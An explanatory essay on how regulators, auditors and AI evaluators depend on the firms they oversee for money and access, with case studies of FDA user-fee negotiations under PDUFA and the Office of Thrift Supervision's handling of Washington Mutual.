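# How safety overseers depend on the firms they oversee for money and access

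## What overseers need from the firms they oversee

A safety overseer is an outside body that checks whether a firm's products, plants or conduct are safe. Some overseers are regulators with legal powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale, bank supervisors examine lenders for signs of trouble, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Others are accounting firms that companies hire to audit their books. The newest kind tests artificial intelligence (AI) and includes government institutes and private evaluators whom developers invite in or pay. Many of these bodies get their money, information or both from the firms they check.

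### Money, information and authority

An overseer needs money to pay inspectors, information to judge what they inspect, and authority to get its judgements followed. In *Independence and the boundaries between regulators and regulatees*, the political scientist Koop similarly lists what regulators take from the industries they regulate: funds, information and legitimacy, meaning that firms accept the regulator's decisions.

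Firms are a convenient source of money because they profit from a licence or a clean audit, and charging them spares the taxpayer. Competition and environmental authorities, which oversee the whole economy, are usually funded by taxes, but regulators of a single sector tend to be funded wholly or partly by fees, as Koop notes. DeMuth and Greve (2016) found that US agencies were relying more than ever on money that Congress had not appropriated. A firm may pay a user fee for a service, such as the review of an application, or a levy, which a rule imposes on every firm in the industry whether or not it requests a service.

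Firms have an even greater advantage in information, because they design the product, run the tests and keep the records. When Merck applied to sell the painkiller Vioxx in Britain, it sent the drug regulator 270 volumes of studies. Heims and Moxon (2023), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, point out that all the data on a new drug come from its maker, an arrangement that protects the maker's intellectual property. Koop doubts that any agency can build all the expertise it needs in-house, and understaffed agencies rely on industry more. Some regulators even let a firm's own employees make certain safety findings on their behalf, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

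AI developers hold an even tighter monopoly, since nobody else has the model before its release. Outside testing at that stage, called pre-deployment testing, requires the developer to open a door, and evaluators distinguish three widths of opening:

- **Black-box access:** the overseer can only send the model queries and read its answers.
- **Grey-box access:** the overseer also sees some of the model's internals or its written reasoning.
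- **White-box access:** the overseer can examine the model fully, including its weights, the numbers that training has set.

The meaning of "grey-box" varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sometimes counts written reasoning as part of black-box access. It also treats background information about the model and the time allowed for testing as separate parts of access, because an evaluator with deep access and four days may learn less than one with shallow access and a month. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats black-box access as the normal case for an outside regulator who arrives after an accident, and anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

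Overseers mostly get their authority from sources other than the firms they oversee. A statute lets a regulator forbid a sale or impose a fine, and it may also grant a right of access, a legal power to enter, inspect, test or demand information without the firm's consent. A hired auditor or an invited evaluator has only the powers and access its contract provides. Even a regulator with binding powers gets quicker compliance from firms that accept its decisions, which is why Koop counts legitimacy among the things an industry can supply.

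Funding dependence exists where a firm or its industry can raise, cut or withdraw the overseer's income, or bargain over the terms of payment. Access dependence exists where the overseer can see only the data, sites, staff or systems that the firm chooses to show. Both can be identified from a budget, statute or contract before the overseer has decided any cases. Dependence is one possible cause of regulatory capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the industry's interest instead of the public's. The hope of a later job in the industry is another. An overseer may deliver bad news despite being dependent, or be captured even if it is funded entirely by taxes.

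### Three questions to ask of each resource

To find out how dependent an overseer is, ask who supplies each resource, who sets its amount and terms, and who can withdraw it.

| Resource | Arrangement | Who supplies it? | Who sets the amount and terms? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Budget from taxes | Taxpayers | Legislature | Legislature |
| Money | Levy | All firms in the industry | A rule | Whoever can change the rule |
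| Money | User fee open to bargaining | Firms that apply | Regulator and industry together | Industry in part, by holding out for other terms |
| Money | Audit or evaluation fee | The firm under review | Firm and overseer, by contract | The firm |
| Information | Right of access | The firm | The law, and the overseer within it | Legislature or courts |
| Information | Voluntary access | The firm | The firm | The firm |
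| Authority | Statute | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature or courts |
| Authority | Contract | The firm | Firm and overseer, by contract | The firm |

A firm supplies the information whether the overseer has a right of access or relies on a voluntary arrangement, so the source of a resource alone shows little about how much the overseer depends on the firm. Who controls the terms and who can stop the supply matter more. Similarly, a levy can raise all of an overseer's funding from industry without giving any single firm power over the overseer.

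Several rows of the table end with the legislature, so overseers depend on politicians too. Politicians can cut the funding of an agency whose findings they dislike. Commentators have often attributed the US Federal Reserve's independence to its funding from outside the congressional budget, though the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) denies that the FDA's negotiated fees give it any such protection. An agency's authority is no more secure than its funding. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, describes members of Congress directing the decisions of nominally independent agencies, and courts reconsidering how far a president may control them. Jamison rejects the idea that an agency is either independent or not. The table supports this view, since an overseer can be safe from firms in one row and exposed to politicians in the next.

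### The price of an adverse finding

A simple model shows why the power to withdraw matters so much. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to report something that a firm will dislike. The expected cost to the overseer is

*expected cost = rise in the chance that the firm withdraws × share of the budget that the firm supplies*

The rise is the chance that a firm withdraws after an adverse finding minus the chance that it withdraws after a favourable one. The subtraction accounts for firms that would have withdrawn anyway.

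In a hypothetical example, an overseer has an income of £10 million, and an adverse finding makes a firm 20 percentage points more likely to take its money elsewhere. If the firm supplies 15% of the overseer's income, the expected cost of the finding is 0.20 × 15%, which is 3% of income, or £300,000. If the firm supplies 1%, the expected cost is 0.2%, or £20,000. The same honest finding therefore has fifteen times the expected cost when it concerns the larger funder. If an industry bargains as one body, the relevant share is the whole industry's. If the industry supplies 60% of the overseer's income, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of withdrawal has an expected cost of 0.6%, or £60,000, which is three times the expected cost for the 1% firm.

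Reducing either factor lowers the cost. Accountancy bodies have mostly tried to limit the share. IFAC, the profession's global federation, accepts in the international ethics code for accountants that fees which a client negotiates and pays might threaten the auditor's independence. For audits of "public interest entities", which include listed companies, ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* describes a 15% threshold for fee dependence. An auditor whose fees from one such client still exceed that share after the fifth year must normally step down, according to IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024). A compulsory levy instead reduces the rise to zero, because the firm cannot withdraw, so the cost is also zero even if that firm pays half the budget.

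The same calculation applies to access, with the testing programme in place of the budget. An evaluator might plan ten tests of AI models in a year, four of them on models from one large developer and one on a model from a small developer. If an adverse report again raises the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.8 of a test, or 8% of the programme, for a report on the large developer and 2% for one on the small developer. The large shares in this example are realistic in that few companies build the most advanced models. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors in the field could stay under the usual limits of 10% or 15% of fees from one client.

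Lost access is harder to replace than lost money, because a grant can cover a budget shortfall but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. A developer can also show its displeasure without ending the relationship, by allowing three days for the next test instead of ten, or black-box access instead of grey-box. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may soften critical conclusions to protect future access, though they infer this pressure from the incentives and do not measure it. The same concern applies to government AI institutes when they need a developer's permission to test.

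### What the model leaves out

The formula counts what an overseer loses by reporting a finding but leaves out what it could lose by burying one, most obviously its reputation. DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from being caught favouring one of them, so its income from the others works as a kind of bond. To add this to the invented numbers, suppose an overseer that buries a finding has a 5% chance of exposure, and that exposure would cost it half of its other income. For the client that supplies 15% of its budget, burying the finding has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × 85%, or about 2.1% of the budget, against 3% for reporting it, so on money alone the overseer would keep quiet. For the 1% client, burying costs about 2.5% and reporting 0.2%, so it would report. Once the chance of exposure passes roughly 7%, reporting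 becomes the cheaper choice for the 15% client too.

In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested whether auditors are more lenient with clients they depend on for fees. They studied the local offices of the five largest American accounting firms, because a client that is trivial to a national firm can be vital to the office that signs its audit. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that were large for their office were more likely, other things equal, to receive a "going concern" report, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, since both risks are greater when a big client collapses.

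This is evidence against the crude version of the model, but it has limits. The paper estimated each client's importance from its sales, not its actual fees. It also measured only a net effect, so the data would look the same if fees did influence auditors but fear of disgrace had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as evidence on a disputed proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting services to audit clients.

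The threat of lawsuits can push overseers toward either strictness or leniency. Investors can sue a lax auditor for more than its annual revenue, but a firm can also sue a strict regulator. Heims and Moxon mention limited evidence that British drug regulators had worried about being sued by firms in cases other than Vioxx.

Eva Heims, a political scientist at the University of York, argues in Futurum's *Do industries influence government regulatory agencies?* that scientists who accept a regulator's lower salary usually do so because they believe in public service, and that this gives some protection against industry influence. Heims also found that regulators sometimes trust firms too much.

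Fear of blame after a disaster also gives officials a strong reason to be strict. When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, politicians and the editor of *The Lancet* attacked the regulators within weeks. But blame comes late, if at all, and a firm can withhold its next contract much sooner. Vioxx had been on sale for five years, and its harm was hard to see because heart attacks are common among the older people who took it.

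### What would count as proof

Since the incentives pull both ways, only evidence can show what dependence does, and scholars disagree about how much evidence an accusation needs. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think critics allege capture far too easily. They define it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By their standard, anyone alleging capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused much of that move. Showing that the industry had a motive or that it gained is not enough.

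In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation, because he expected the regulator to come to share the railroads' view over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it records only a prediction by an interested party, not anything the regulator did.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. They also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation.

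Heims agrees that evidence is needed and told Futurum that industry influence is "very difficult to show with good evidence". Heims and Moxon disagree with Carpenter and Moss about intent, since a regulator who shares an industry's outlook may favour it without anyone having planned this. Their Vioxx study traced thirteen steps in the British regulator's handling of the drug through official papers, including some obtained under freedom of information law. One adviser on the drug safety committee was leading a Merck-funded trial of Vioxx. He stayed in the room for a key discussion of the drug's risks but took no part in the decision, and the committee voted for a stricter label. Heims and Moxon concluded that capture was limited at most.

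The researchers saw no sign that concern over fees drove any of the decisions, though they add that fees may shape how an agency organises its work and call for more research. Their method could hardly have settled the matter, because the regulator drew on industry fees throughout and there was no fee-free period to compare. Their findings on information are more troubling than the verdict on capture suggests. The regulator put randomised trials above other studies, and companies control most such trials. This dependence on companies for access to evidence did harm by slowing action on a dangerous drug, even with little or no capture.

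To show that dependence changes findings, a researcher needs cases in which the dependence varies and little else does. One approach compares two overseers of the same firms, as in studies of American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. Because both rate the same bank, its condition cannot explain a gap between their ratings, though a difference in staff or mandate might. Randomly assigning overseers to firms is stronger, because firms can no longer pick a lenient one. Carpenter and Moss say that this kind of inference is usually impossible in regulation, but researchers achieved it in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A third approach uses a rule change that alters only the dependence, such as replacing a negotiated fee with a levy of the same size, and compares overseers under the new rule with others still under the old one.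 Such changes are rare, since legislatures tend to act after a scandal and change budgets, powers and leadership together.

Each of these designs can show that an independent overseer is harsher, but not that it is more accurate, because an overseer can also err by condemning a safe product. Checking accuracy requires a further step, such as sending a second team to repeat a sample of the inspections.

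## Fees negotiated with the industry: drug regulators

Drug companies pay for more than three-quarters of the FDA's work reviewing new prescription medicines. They do so under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress passed in 1992 and has renewed every five years since. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry's trade associations over how much companies will pay and what they will get in return, including deadlines for the FDA's decisions. The agency publishes minutes of these talks, so outsiders can follow the bargaining.

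### The bargain of 1992

In the 1980s Americans often waited for medicines that Europeans could already buy, a delay that critics called the drug lag. By 1992 the FDA was taking more than 29 months on average to review an application, and other countries were first to approve 70% of new medicines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby arguing for renewal of the fee programme, but Andrew Kish, who leads programme analysis at the FDA's drug centre, also recalls backlogs, long reviews and too few staff, as Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. Congress had long required a decision within 180 days, but the agency had too few reviewers to meet that deadline.

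According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, companies agreed to pay for the reviewers if the fees were reasonable, all the money went to improving drug review, and the FDA committed to reform and to specific review targets. Because of the limit on spending, the FDA could not use fee money to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale for the first ten years. Vioxx reached American pharmacies in 1999, while that restriction was in force.

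### What companies pay

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it does not, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company also pays an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each eligible approved drug. The FDA aims to raise 80% of its fee revenue from programme fees and 20% from application fees.

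In fiscal year 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in appropriations on drug review, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. Fees therefore covered about 77% of the total. Kish put the share at 7% in 1993 and 78% in 2024. Across the whole agency, which also oversees food and medical devices, fees make up about half the budget.

The fee schedule gives the FDA almost no direct reward for approving a drug. A company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the agency decides, and the FDA pools the money rather than tying it to one review. An approval does add a programme fee, but the agency sets fees each year to meet a revenue target, so in later years an extra product mostly lowers what other companies pay. Even before that adjustment, one more programme fee is less than 0.03% of the target of about $1.5 billion. A company unhappy with the FDA's decision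 also cannot take its application to a rival American regulator. In the model of the price of an adverse finding, the chance that any single firm will withdraw its money is close to zero.

The industry acting together is a different matter, because it supplies 77% of the money and negotiates the terms as a body.

### The trigger

Congress wanted fees to add to public money and not to replace it. The FDA may therefore collect and spend fees only in years that meet three conditions, known as triggers:

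- Congress gives the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, after inflation. In 2025 the appropriation was $3.5 billion against a floor of $1.6 billion.
- An appropriations act states how much the agency may collect in fees.
- The FDA spends at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, after inflation. In 2025 it spent $399 million against a floor of $288 million.

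These floors require a minimum amount of public money rather than a minimum share of the cost. Drug review has grown greatly since 1997 while the floor has risen only with inflation, so the industry's share could climb this far without breaking the rule. If the FDA had spent only the minimum of $288 million in public money in 2025, and the same amount from fees as it did, companies would have covered 83% of the cost and the trigger would still have been satisfied.

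The trigger also makes budget cuts more dangerous, because the FDA loses its fees as well if an administration or Congress pushes public spending below the floor. After mass layoffs at the agency in 2025, the trade press worried that the separate fee programme for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, would miss its spending floor. Citeline's *PDUFA VII Communications* carried a warning that staff who collected the fees anyway could face a fine or jail. The General Accounting Office (2002), as Congress's audit agency was then called, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* that the FDA had cut staff and resources for its other work to keep spending on drug review above the floor.

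### What companies get

The FDA lists what it promises in return for the fees in a "commitment letter". Its best-known promise is to act on 90% of applications for new kinds of drug within ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, both counted from the end of a 60-day initial check. The Chamber's figures for current median approval times, 12 months for standard reviews and 8 months for priority reviews, match these targets plus the initial check.

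To "act" means to decide, so a refusal meets the deadline as well as an approval does. The FDA refuses by sending a complete response letter, which lists what the company must fix. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications submitted in fiscal year 2024. It approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review. Roughly a quarter to a third of applicants therefore paid in full without winning approval at the first attempt.

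The FDA pays no fine for a late decision. The deadlines still have force because the agency will soon have to negotiate with the same companies again and then go before Congress, and it will have to explain its record to both.

### Renewal every five years

The American Action Forum's *Primer* sets out the steps the law requires for these negotiations. The FDA begins with a public meeting and a comment period. While it negotiates with industry, it must consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly and publish minutes of each industry meeting within 30 days. It then publishes the draft deal, takes further comments, holds another public meeting and sends the package to Congress. For PDUFA VIII, which would run from October 2027 to September 2032, the package must reach Congress by 15 January 2027.

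Unless Congress passes a new law by 1 October 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees. The agency keeps a reserve in case this happens. At the end of fiscal year 2025 it held $414 million in unspent fees, but Congress had not yet appropriated about $78 million of that. The rest would have covered about 13 weeks of spending at that year's rate.

The president signed the 2022 renewal on 30 September, the last possible day. The FDA drew on its reserves and pleaded with companies to pay quickly, as the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reported. So much money depends on the deadline that people in Washington often regard renewal as "must pass" legislation, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* notes. Congress can rewrite the deal and often adds other FDA measures to the bill, but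 it receives a package that the FDA and industry have already negotiated, with a deadline for passing it.

### Who sat at the table for PDUFA VIII

The latest talks opened in November 2025. Eleven FDA officials met seventeen industry representatives at the steering committee on 6 November, according to the FDA (2025) minutes. The representatives came from BIO, PhRMA, which represents large drug makers, and the trade association for non-prescription medicines. Several worked for companies whose products the FDA reviews, including Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Vertex.

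The FDA met patient and consumer groups separately and far less often. The list of meetings in its *PDUFA VIII* shows 57 sessions with industry and three with everyone else between early November and 9 January. FDA officials presented parts of the programme to the groups, heard their views and later summarised them for industry. In February, for example, officials told industry that the groups feared that staff cuts, interference by agency leaders and wider use of fast-track approvals were eroding trust in the FDA's standards.

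On 20 April 2026 the FDA presented a nearly complete agreement to the groups (FDA, 2026). Some welcomed its plans for rare diseases and manufacturing quality. Others worried that speed would take priority over safety, and objected that independent researchers would be excluded from new twice-yearly meetings between the FDA and industry about the system for monitoring drugs on the market. They also noted that the agreement contained no measure of public health, so nobody could tell from it whether the fees were producing safer drugs.

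A last meeting on 20 May, held after the negotiations had ended, took half an hour. The groups asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law along with the commitment letter. The FDA said it would consider doing so but noted that this would depart from past practice. The request mattered because changes to the fees themselves require legislation and do not appear in the letter. Under the previous deal, the package sent to Congress included proposed statutory text (Congressional Record, 2022).

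In August the FDA described the fee changes in a public notice and said the deal met many priorities of both the public and industry. According to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026), public comments were unlikely to reopen negotiations but could still influence the debate in Congress.

### How a penalty became a discount

The hardest bargaining was over phase 1 trials, the small early studies in which researchers usually give a drug to people for the first time. Many companies run them abroad. As part of the Trump administration's "America First" agenda, the FDA proposed lowering the application fee for drugs with phase 1 trials in the United States and raising it for the rest. Companies that tested abroad would also start paying annual fees years earlier, once they asked the FDA for permission to test the drug in people.

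Industry negotiators said they shared the goal but objected to the early fees. At the following week's meeting (FDA, 2025), they pointed out that 90% of drugs fail before anyone applies to sell them, so early fees would fall mainly on drugs that failed. They also argued that companies go abroad because trials there are quicker, cheaper and simpler, which a fee would not change. In January they cited a 2018 Senate report that complained of fee talks which "presume that Congress will adopt suggested statutory changes". By 29 January the two sides had recorded an impasse over the early fees, because the FDA had not answered industry's questions about how the fees would work.

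The FDA conceded in two steps. On 12 February it dropped the early fees but kept a gap between the application fees for domestic and foreign testing. Two weeks later industry's negotiators called a threefold gap "excessively punitive" and proposed charging half the normal fee for drugs tested domestically and the normal fee for all others. The FDA accepted on 5 March. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) described the change as a shift from a $10 million penalty for first-in-human trials overseas to a $2 million discount for domestic ones.

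The companies that pay the fees held out and got better terms, which shows how the FDA depends on their money. But when industry wanted the FDA to speed up its review of requests to begin human trials, the agency refused to discuss it. The FDA also got industry to agree to restrict the small-business fee waiver to American companies and to add a new fee when a company seeks approval for the first common use of a drug approved only for a rare disease. On that fee, the FDA again accepted industry's offer, which was half the normal rate.

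None of this shows that companies can buy an approval. The dispute was over industrial policy, which is not closely related to drug safety, and industry's objections to the early fees were reasonable. On staffing, the companies even pressed for a stronger regulator. They questioned how the FDA's reported payroll could have risen in a year of layoffs and departures, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*, and sought assurance that money reserved for payroll could be spent only on payroll. The final deal sets aside funds to restore the review staff to its 2025 level, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII*.

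Technical talks ended on 15 May 2026. The FDA published the proposed letter in August, with comments due by 16 October, and Congress has yet to pass the renewal. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but a senior FDA official expects the result to make little difference, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects the new Congress to defend orderly procedure at the FDA if the drug industry can help get the fee bill passed. This condition suggests that the FDA depends on the companies it regulates for political support as well as fees, because it needs them to argue for its budget in Congress.

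### Higher shares abroad

Other countries rely on industry money even more heavily. Demasi (2022), in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, collected these figures for six regulators:

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia: Therapeutic Goods Administration | 96% |
| European Union: European Medicines Agency | 89% |
| United Kingdom: Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 86% |
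| Japan: Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency | 85% |
| United States: FDA | 65% |
| Canada: Health Canada | 50.5% |

Demasi's American figure is lower than the 77% for 2025 because it covers more of the FDA's drug work than just the review of new prescription medicines.

The ranking does not measure the industry's power over each agency. A regulator can take nearly all its money from companies without negotiating a commitment letter with them. European Union legislation, for instance, fixes the European agency's fees. The table also does not show which agencies are lenient.

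### Approvals just before the deadline

The best-known evidence against PDUFA concerns its deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined when the FDA had approved new drugs since 1950. After PDUFA introduced the deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. For drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, the researchers compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

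The drugs approved near the deadline did worse. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and their odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the estimate substantially.

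Three FDA staff members, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008), addressed that weakness in a reply to the same journal. They wrote that the data contained errors and that the FDA's records showed no statistically significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors reanalysed their data and stood by their conclusion. The exchange settled less than both parties suggested, because there were so few withdrawals on either side.

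Later studies had more data. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their results on the FDA's outside advisory committees also suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review. A different team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), followed 222 drugs and biological products the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, they report that 32% had at least one safety event after approval, meaning a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an FDA safety alert. Such events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to the deadline.

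In the same study, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, which is evidence against the view that speed itself is the danger. The most likely reason is that reviewers finish the easy cases early, while the difficult ones run up against the deadline. If so, some of the extra harm near the deadline comes from the drugs and not from the rush. The comparison group in the 2008 study also included drugs approved after a missed deadline, which were presumably hard cases too. This weakens the objection that harder cases explain the extra harm, but does not rule it out. A deadline effect is probable, but its size is uncertain because nobody has assigned deadlines at random.

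Research on review speed in general is more divided. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link after adjusting for each drug's novelty and how widely it was used. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings And Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) estimated that, over up to 16 years of follow-up, there were 26.7 withdrawals or new black-box warnings per 100 drugs approved after PDUFA, against 21.2 per 100 approved before it. But doctors and regulators may also have become quicker to spot and act on harm, so the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect.

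In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh these harms against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs sooner. They estimated that earlier access under PDUFA had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Under worst-case assumptions, they estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. Even the low estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that. However, the estimate of harm leaves out side effects from drugs that stayed on sale.

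### Money or deadlines?

The deadline studies cannot prove that industry money corrupts drug review, though critics often cite them as proof. Companies funded the FDA under PDUFA throughout the period of the safety comparisons, so the source of the money cannot explain why drugs approved in one month did worse than drugs approved in another. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines and staff might bunch its approvals in the same way.

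In *Approval Times For New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) examined the FDA's staffing and approval times from before and after 1992. They found that more staff led to faster approvals, and that the source of the funding mattered far less. This supports the defenders' claim that fees worked by paying for reviewers, but undercuts their case for fees in particular, since taxes could have paid for the same people.

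Whether fee income by itself makes the FDA more lenient remains untested, because fees, deadlines and extra staff all arrived together in 1992.

The fees still influence the FDA indirectly, because the deadlines were among the conditions industry set for its support. Companies also secured the early ban on spending fees on drugs already on sale, which left the agency well equipped to approve medicines but poorly equipped to monitor them afterwards. Such terms determine in advance what the agency will measure and where its staff will spend their time, even if no reviewer favours any company. Congress could reduce this influence by keeping the fees but setting the goals itself, or by replacing negotiated fees with a levy.

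The PDUFA VIII letter leaves the main review deadlines unchanged but would allow an extension when an inspection finds faults at a factory. The company could meet the FDA to discuss repairs, and the agency could then extend its deadline once, by three months, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If the rush before a deadline does cause harm, drugs that receive the extension should have fewer manufacturing problems after approval than drugs from factories with similar faults that the FDA approved by the original deadline.

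## Fees from firms that can choose their overseer: banks and hired auditors

Unlike a drug company, an American bank can switch regulators, and the regulator it leaves may lose the bank's fees. A company has even more freedom with its auditor, because it chooses the auditor, negotiates the price and decides whether to rehire it. An AI developer has similar freedom when it pays an outside evaluator. The same fee therefore puts more pressure on an overseer when the firm paying it can leave.

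### How a bank changes its supervisor

Every American bank needs a charter, a licence from a state or the federal government. The type of charter determines who supervises the bank (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013). Before the 2008 financial crisis, only two federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), got their funding from fees on the banks they supervised, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

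| Charter | Who supervised the bank | Did the federal supervisor live on fees tied to the charter? |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | Yes |
| Federal thrift, a bank that mostly makes home loans | OTS | Yes |
| State bank inside the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and Federal Reserve | No |
| State bank outside the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | No |

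The FDIC collects money from banks as premiums for insuring their deposits. An insured bank owes these premiums under any charter, so it cannot avoid them by switching charters.

Banks of every size use their ability to choose a supervisor. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national charter to a state one and back again between 1996 and 2010. Small banks often prefer state charters, partly because the supervisory fees are lower, and state banking departments advertise how accessible they are. Defenders of the system think that competition between supervisors reduces needless rules and lets banks escape a tyrannical supervisor. Critics fear a "competition for laxity", as Agarwal and colleagues call it, citing a 1974 warning by the Federal Reserve's chairman Arthur Burns.

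### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision in 1989 in response to a wave of thrift failures. The agency charged each thrift a fee twice a year, based on its size, condition and complexity. The fee was formally compulsory, but a thrift could avoid it by switching to a different charter.

Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift, paid OTS the most. From 2003 to 2008 it paid at least $30 million a year, or 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

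Under the model of the price of an adverse finding, OTS stood to lose far more by enforcing against Washington Mutual than against a typical thrift. If Washington Mutual's $30 million in annual fees was 15% of OTS's revenue, OTS took in about $200 million a year. If tough enforcement made any thrift 10 percentage points more likely to switch regulators, enforcement against Washington Mutual would have had an expected cost of $3 million a year. OTS oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009, and if that many had split the remaining $170 million equally, the expected cost of enforcement against one of them would have been about $22,000 a year.

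OTS would also lose the fees if Washington Mutual collapsed, so even an agency that cared only about its income had a reason to keep the bank sound. But a bank can change its charter within months, while bad mortgages may take years to make it fail.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had also gained from a switch. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national charter and became a thrift, moving from the OCC to OTS. OTS listed the conversion among the major developments in its western region. In one of its annual reports, it printed a letter from a thrift executive urging it to promote the "very extensive benefits" of its charter. Some of those benefits were commercial. Wachovia, a big bank, was using a thrift charter to lend nationwide. Countrywide's move is therefore weak evidence that it wanted a softer supervisor, but it does show that firms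 paying large fees could and did switch supervisors.

#### What OTS found and what it did

Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and at Long Beach, its subprime lender, which specialised in loans to people with poor credit. The examiners criticised weak lending standards, unreliable property appraisals and poor control of risk year after year. Yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations learned from interviews that OTS officials had not discussed enforcement among themselves until 2008.

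John Reich, the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email. He told the Senate that the word was a habit from his years working on Capitol Hill. In July 2008 he wrote to the bank's chief executive that OTS would require a memorandum of understanding, an informal and unpublished agreement to fix problems. He apologised twice for giving the news by email, and admitted that outsiders would probably be surprised that no such agreement already existed. OTS did not impose it until September, three weeks before the bank failed. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) that OTS should have followed its own policies and taken formal action much earlier.

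OTS also relied largely on Washington Mutual's own database to track whether managers had acted on the agency's findings, though at other thrifts it tracked this itself. In 2006 the bank stopped marking repeat findings in the database, which made it harder to see which problems it had left unfixed.

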